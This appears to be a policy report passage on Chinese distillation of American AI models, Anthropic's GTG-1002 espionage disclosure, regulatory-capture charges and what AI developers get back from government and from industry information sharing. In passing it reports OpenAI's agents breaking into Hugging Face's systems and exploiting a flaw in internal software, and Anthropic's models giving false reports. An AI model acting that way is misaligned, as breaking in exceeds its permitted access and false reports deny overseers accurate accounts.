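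Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, had reached a more cautious view in the spring. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up, and said the public evidence did not show how much it helped. She also warned against measures aimed only at distillation because they could take staff and money away from problems such as Chinese use of AI for hacking.

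Better evidence on that question came in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. It found that the use of American models' output had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry. The documents don't show who was behind Anthropic's 24,000 accounts, but they come from the people doing the distilling rather than their American competitors.

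An anonymous source familiar with Z.AI's work also told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model. If so, Z.AI was presumably relying on Claude's answers. Z.AI did not immediately comment. The effect may differ between companies. The technology blog Interconnected argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good training data, and that the country's technology giants need distillation much less.

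### What Congress made of GTG-1002

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supported a wider range of arguments than distillation did. Afterwards, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's report encouraged security teams to try AI for defence, which would also bring business to companies that sell AI.

At the House Homeland Security hearing that December, Logan Graham used the case to ask for stronger channels to the government, while Representative Seth Magaziner used it to demand more of Anthropic. Other members asked about the government's own performance. Only some of these points depend on whether China was responsible. A bank, for example, needs a warning about an intruder whether the intruder works for Beijing or a criminal gang.

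A disclosure can also lose its caveats when it is repeated in Congress. Anthropic said in February that it could see use of its own service and had help from partners in some cases. In April, Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China, told members that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. That is a fair summary of what the companies had said, but it does not mean that several investigators had confirmed the accusation.

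A company also cannot control how Congress uses what it publishes. In July 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI a letter questioning how securely it ran its tests, and they relied on what OpenAI had published to describe the Hugging Face attack.

### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few firms in it, bends regulation to serve itself. Some suspect that the leading AI developers exaggerate dangers so that governments will impose rules their smaller or more open competitors cannot meet.

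In 2023, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying", as quoted by Futurism. He repeated the charge about the GTG-1002 report, calling Anthropic's studies "dubious", according to The Stack. In 2026, after leaving Meta, he said companies like Anthropic were in effect lobbying to make open-source AI illegal (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reported.

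The charge fits GTG-1002 poorly. The attackers used Claude, a closed model, so a ban on open models would not have stopped them. Anthropic could argue that it caught them because it could monitor how they used a closed model, which is a real advantage over open models. But its report did not ask for restrictions on open models, and many readers probably came away more worried about Claude.

The charge of commercial self-interest is more plausible for the distillation complaints. Several of the accused laboratories give away their weights and undercut American developers on price. In its February post, Anthropic warns that the danger "multiplies" if these laboratories release distilled models openly. A government that acted on that warning would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. Tom's Hardware makes a similar point, that the companies tend to describe a threat to their business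 as a threat to national security.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it has also supported rules that bind it, including California's SB 53. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a rich company may not mind rules it can easily afford. A stronger reply is that a motive is very little evidence of whether an accusation is true, since a company that wants a policy may still be reporting a real threat.

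The developers also hold evidence that nobody else has. If outsiders ignored every disclosure from a company with a stake in the policy, they would have almost no evidence about distillation or state hackers' use of AI. That stake matters more for what a company leaves out than for what it publishes. Anthropic, for example, might be slower to publish a case in which the distiller was an American customer with a large contract, and readers would never know about the delay.

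### A test for interested disclosures

Four questions help readers decide how much of a disclosure to believe: whether outsiders can check the evidence, whether the proposed remedy follows from the facts, whether the company also publishes information that hurts it, and whether anyone independent has confirmed the claim. The table applies these questions to Anthropic's two best-known disclosures.

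| Question | Distillation, February 2026 | GTG-1002, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence? | Very little: counts and types of evidence, but no logs | Very little: no technical indicators, and attribution evidence mostly in later interviews |
| Does the remedy follow? | Yes for blocking accounts and sharing information; only partly for chip controls | Yes for better sharing of threat information |
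| Does it publish what hurts it? | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Independent confirmation? | Partial: Reuters on the general practice, and perhaps the US agencies | None in public |

Anthropic has disclosed break-ins and false reports by its own models, which didn't benefit the company, though often late and with details missing. The GTG-1002 report was awkward for Anthropic because Claude had done much of the hacking, but it also advertised Claude's abilities. In the February post, Anthropic admits that three competitors extracted answers on a huge scale before it stopped them. The post omits how many legitimate customers Anthropic blocked by mistake while looking for them, which would help readers judge its detection methods.

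Given these answers, it is reasonable to believe that Chinese laboratories distilled Claude extensively and that the three that Anthropic named were probably among them. It is much less clear how far this explains their progress, so the case for chip controls has to rest mainly on other evidence. With GTG-1002, the remedy of better warnings for victims is easier to accept than the attribution, because the warnings would be worth having even if Anthropic were wrong about who the hackers worked for. Sanctions on China over the campaign, by contrast, would do real damage if the attribution were mistaken.

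Anthropic could make its evidence easier to check without publishing anything useful to distillers. Toner suggests letting outside auditors check sensitive information at a developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She had safety information in mind, but an auditor could also take a random sample of the 16 million exchanges, examine how Anthropic had linked the accounts, and report how many of the sampled exchanges looked like distillation and how many looked like somebody fixing a bug. The audit would not provide access to the laboratories' training records, which are in China.

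## What firms get back from government

A company that reports the theft of its model weights takes on legal costs and may face tighter control, so it can reasonably ask what the government will do in return. More useful help would make reporting worthwhile even for a company that thinks it could probably keep the theft secret.

Reciprocity means that the government gives a reporting company something it lacked. That could be:

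- information, such as the name of the group behind an intrusion, or a warning that the group is preparing another;
- action against the attacker, such as an indictment, sanctions, a seizure of servers or an official statement of who was responsible;
- practical help during an incident, such as specialists who can examine malware or test a repair.

Only a few public cases show an AI developer receiving any of these, and in some of them the developer had not reported anything.

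| Case | What the government is known to have given | Did it follow the company's own report? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, theft by Linwei Ding | A search, a prosecution and an order to pay Google's losses | Yes |
| OpenAI, tests of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Details of two security flaws | No, it came from a testing agreement |
| Anthropic, GTG-1002, 2025 | Nothing | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, distillation, 2026 | Diplomatic warnings and a public advisory | Yes, though officials said they also had information |
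| Anthropic, Fable 5 shutdown, June 2026 | Tests of a repair | No, the government had imposed the restrictions |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nothing | – |
| Several developers, weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | A joint assessment of the danger | Yes |

### Help that followed a report

Google got the clearest benefit. Its referral of Ding led to a search within weeks and eventually to a conviction. But Google already knew who had taken its files, and Ding was in California, where the FBI could arrest him. A developer that reports hackers working from Beijing or Moscow can't expect the same result.

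The distillation complaints come closest to a case of government action against foreign culprits. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats on April 24 to warn other governments about the same three companies, and sent Beijing a formal message. The NSA, CISA and FBI named all three in their September advisory.

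The sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the complaints helped prompt the response. The White House said in April that it had its own information about the campaigns. Even if some of the evidence in the September advisory came from the developers, the advisory would still be useful to them, because a foreign government or a cloud company is more likely to act on a warning from the NSA than on a complaint from a competitor of the accused.

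The diplomatic warnings had no obvious effect on the distillers. The campaign that Anthropic later attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba began on April 22, two days before the message to Beijing, and continued for six weeks after it.

The companies that reported weaknesses in cryptography instead got a joint assessment of the danger in return. A developer may be able to show that an encryption method is weaker than people thought, but the agencies, not the developer, know which military systems depend on it. There was no attacker to catch, so the case doesn't show what happens after an intrusion.

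Companies can also get some help from the courts without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to others. A federal court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft investigated the group and paid the lawyers itself, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

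### Help that had another cause

The best public example of useful information from the government came from routine testing. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI found a way around the remaining defences. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

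CAISI could do this because OpenAI had given it access under their agreement. There had been no attack for OpenAI to report. The case shows that government specialists can tell a leading developer something new about its own product, and that the developer will act on it quickly.

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic are a much less encouraging case. CAISI's favourable test of the company's new safeguard probably helped end the shutdown, but Anthropic needed that help only because another part of CAISI's department had restricted its models.

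It isn't publicly known whether anyone told Anthropic before June 12 about the Chinese-linked entity that, according to the White House, had access to Mythos. If Anthropic didn't already know, a private warning would have let it close the accounts and look for others like them. Officials may have had reasons not to warn the company, such as a sensitive source or doubts about how it would respond. Or they may have warned Anthropic and been unhappy with the answer.

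Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides lacked agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. She thinks it left little trust between the government and the leading developers. That matters for what firms get back because officials are less likely to share sensitive intelligence with a company they are in a dispute with.

### Cases with no known return

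More than a year after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, the US government was not publicly known to have indicted or sanctioned anyone for it, or to have officially attributed it to China. Such cases can take years. In 2020, the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with hacking the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. An investigation into GTG-1002 could be well under way.

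Hugging Face told law enforcement about the July break-in, but it learned who was responsible from OpenAI. The FBI may have helped in ways neither company has described, but it would not comment on the incident. The SweetSpecter tip to OpenAI, the most useful warning about state-linked hackers that a developer is known to have received, also probably came from a private company, a security firm.

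Outsiders can judge some kinds of help more easily than others. Indictments and sanctions usually become public, so their absence is fairly good evidence that the government has not yet taken those steps. A phone call from the NSA to a developer's head of security leaves no public trace, so the published record would look much the same whether there were dozens of such calls in 2026 or none.

### What developers say they receive

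Developers say much more about what they want from government than about what they get. Logan Graham asked Congress for faster sharing in December 2025, and the following April OpenAI published a cybersecurity plan calling for faster exchange of threat intelligence. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that the company wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses", including those for sharing intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Judging by this wording, OpenAI was probably not satisfied with its connection to those structures.

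The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the industry's fullest statement on the subject. Its director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many leading developers already had voluntary channels with the government, including with CAISI (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He asked policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of building new ones. He also wanted clearer guidance on when information a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

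Meserole's written testimony doesn't describe any warning that a developer received through these channels. He may have left such examples out because they were confidential, and a witness who wants a good relationship with an agency has little reason to complain about it to Congress. He also advised that the channels should carry a small number of useful signals rather than a lot of information. That is sensible, since developers have little use for vague daily warnings and CAISI has little use for a report on every near-miss.

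In slides for NIST's workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, described incident reporting as "uni-directional", typically running from industry to an authority. It described incident response, the work of containing an attack and recovering from it, as running in both directions. Under this distinction, a company is more likely to get help by asking for it during an attack than by filing a report.

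Officials tend to answer with general assurances. When the White House launched a cybersecurity programme in July 2026, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the government stood "shoulder to shoulder" with American innovators. In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models able to overwhelm many organisations' defences were months away, according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. They advised companies to patch their software and limit access to critical systems. This guidance was useful to a small manufacturer, but the companies building those models presumably knew it already.

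Secrecy explains some of this reticence. Hersman writes that knowledge of how hostile groups try to obtain and use AI remains behind "highly classified walls", and a specific warning could reveal how an agency learned of a plot. The other likely reason is staffing. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* notes that the field has few technical experts and that almost all of them work in the private sector.

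### Promises to share

The White House made its first promises in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, power companies and other industries already have centres like this, where members report attacks and receive warnings based on other members' reports. The plan also recommended that the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies help leading AI developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal employees.

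The second recommendation is closer to what a developer would want. The proposed centre was meant to share information among critical infrastructure companies, and AI was not an official critical infrastructure sector. The plan set no deadline for either recommendation, and the centre was not publicly known to have opened by early December 2026.

In an April 2026 memorandum on distillation, Michael Kratsios wrote that the administration would tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including "the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security). It would also help them coordinate their defences, according to Defense One (2026). The memorandum was a policy statement rather than a binding rule (The Next Web).

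Information about the actors would be the most valuable thing for firms to get back. A developer can see thousands of accounts sending similar requests, but it often can't see who is paying the reseller behind them. In an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding distillation among ordinary traffic to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". An intelligence agency that knew which reseller a Chinese laboratory was using could tell the developer where to look.

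The September advisory, issued four and a half months after this promise, is the only published sign that it was kept. The advisory identified the actors, but by the agencies' own dates, DeepSeek's campaign had ended in mid-2025, so at least for that campaign it was more useful as an official accusation than as a warning. Agencies may have given developers more current information privately during the summer.

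On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a broader order on AI and national security. It directs agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The recipients of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) include the FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence. Their staff are among the most likely to discover a foreign operation against a developer. They could protect the developer by warning it, or by disrupting the hackers abroad, in which case the company might never know it had been helped.

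Congress could make these promises easier to check. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a distillation bill that a House committee approved in April, would require the executive branch to report on the assistance it gives to owners of AI models, with annual updates for three years. It would also create a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to send information to the government. Just Security presumes that the government would use the same channel to share information with companies, but its account of the bill mentions explicit provisions only for companies sending information to the government.

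An official count of warnings would help even without a new law. An agency could say, for example, that it privately warned AI developers 14 times in a year, and that eight of those warnings followed a company's own report. The count would reveal no sources, and it would give a developer's lawyers something better than assurances to rely on.

### What Gold Eagle does

The government's most prominent offer of help is Gold Eagle, the programme Cairncross praised in July. Trump ordered its creation in his executive order of June 2. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and companies take part voluntarily.

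Gold Eagle exists because AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month of Project Glasswing, their effort to secure important software with Claude Mythos Preview, according to FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026). People can't check and repair flaws that quickly. Several companies may also scan the same program and report the same flaw.

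The process works roughly as follows:

1. A company or researcher finds a flaw, often with an AI model, and sends in a report.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. If the report meets the usual standards, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform that CISA already uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.
4. The software's maker prepares a patch, and the agencies help to decide which patches are most urgent and get them to the organisations that need them.

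ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the first three steps and says CISA intends the programme to supplement private efforts rather than replace them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds the work on patches.

AI developers mostly supply information to Gold Eagle, since their models find the flaws. But they also run a lot of software made by others, so they benefit when someone else's report leads to a patch. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in software that the company used internally. Any other developer using that software would have wanted it patched before its own agents or a foreign hacker found the flaw.

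But developers who receive a report about a flaw don't learn from it whether a foreign intelligence service is targeting them, which of their employees the service has been writing to, or what it hopes to steal. A spy may not need a flaw. Ding used his own account, and the SweetSpecter group relied on staff opening an attachment.

There is no public account of Gold Eagle warning an AI developer about a state that was targeting it, and the programme's design gives little reason to expect one. Every function described by the White House (2026) and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* concerns finding, checking or repairing flaws. The White House did say that Gold Eagle would deliver "threat and remediation information" to defenders, and "threat" could cover the plans of a foreign state. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the Treasury also had to consult the Pentagon, through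 the director of the NSA, when setting up the programme, so Gold Eagle has a connection to an agency that collects such intelligence.

The vulnerability clearinghouse may struggle even to do its stated job. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. FDD warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws will attract hackers. Adding intelligence about hostile states would make the store more attractive to them, which is a fair argument for holding that intelligence separately.

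CSIS proposes a separate system for tracking breaches, to help spot similar attacks and identify the states or criminals behind them. CISA would lead the design, and a new federally funded research centre would later take over the routine work. A developer that reported an intrusion to such a system could learn that other companies had seen the same intruder. For now, it depends on someone at the FBI or CISA making the connection and being allowed to share it.

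### The bargain in banking

Banks have got further than AI developers in getting a promise in return for their reports. A federal rule requires banks to tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. The regulators have promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, but the promise is in an unenforceable memo (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

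The banks had good reason to ask, because in 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its emails. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly reduced what they sent it electronically. On December 1, 2026, the heads of four financial regulators again defended their security before a House committee, this time after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

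The arrangement favors the regulators, who have given themselves twice as long as the banks and face no penalty for missing the deadline. It is also narrow, because a bank learns only that someone may have stolen its confidential files from a regulator, not who is trying to break into the bank itself.

No published commitment sets how soon the government would have to tell an AI developer that hackers had copied the developer's account of its own weaknesses from an FBI or White House system. A promise to do so within a set time would be fairly easy for the government to make. Emil Michael could include it in the reporting system he is designing, and no agency would have to reveal what it knows about foreign spies.

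### Developers warning one another

When the government is slow to share information or shares none, developers can get some of it from their competitors. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats to their most advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, dangerous new abilities in the models, and attempts to gain unauthorised access. For attempts at unauthorised access, members can exchange the names of suspected attackers and indicators of compromise.

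The Frontier Model Forum said in its *Progress Update* that its members had shared information of all three kinds by February 2026. It said this had helped them improve their security, but it didn't say how often they shared information or describe any attack that the sharing had stopped. The Forum also planned to build further channels between industry and governments "as needed".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to share signs of distillation, according to people cited in an April 2026 Bloomberg report, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two declined to comment. A reseller that Anthropic has just banned may well become an OpenAI customer next, so its payment details and network addresses would be useful within hours. The companies could also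 compare their records on the Chinese teams that followed Teacher Li.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle than privacy law to sharing information about distillation, because the antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not cover it. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared.

According to the Just Security article, narrow sharing of this kind would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers are likely to slow it down anyway. The Law Reform Institute, the author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the FTC for a joint statement like their 2014 one, which said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Meserole asked Congress for similar guidance. The government could help developers in this way without declassifying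 anything.

The Forum can't fully replace the government, however. Its members can ban the same spy from six services, but they can't arrest him, sanction his employer or intercept his superiors' discussions of their next target. They are also rivals, so a company that describes a serious weakness in its model to the Forum reveals it to competitors.

Membership also limits information sharing. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with outside companies, starting with other leading AI developers. Hugging Face was not a member when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that July. OpenAI, which was a member, contacted Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had published its own account of the attack.
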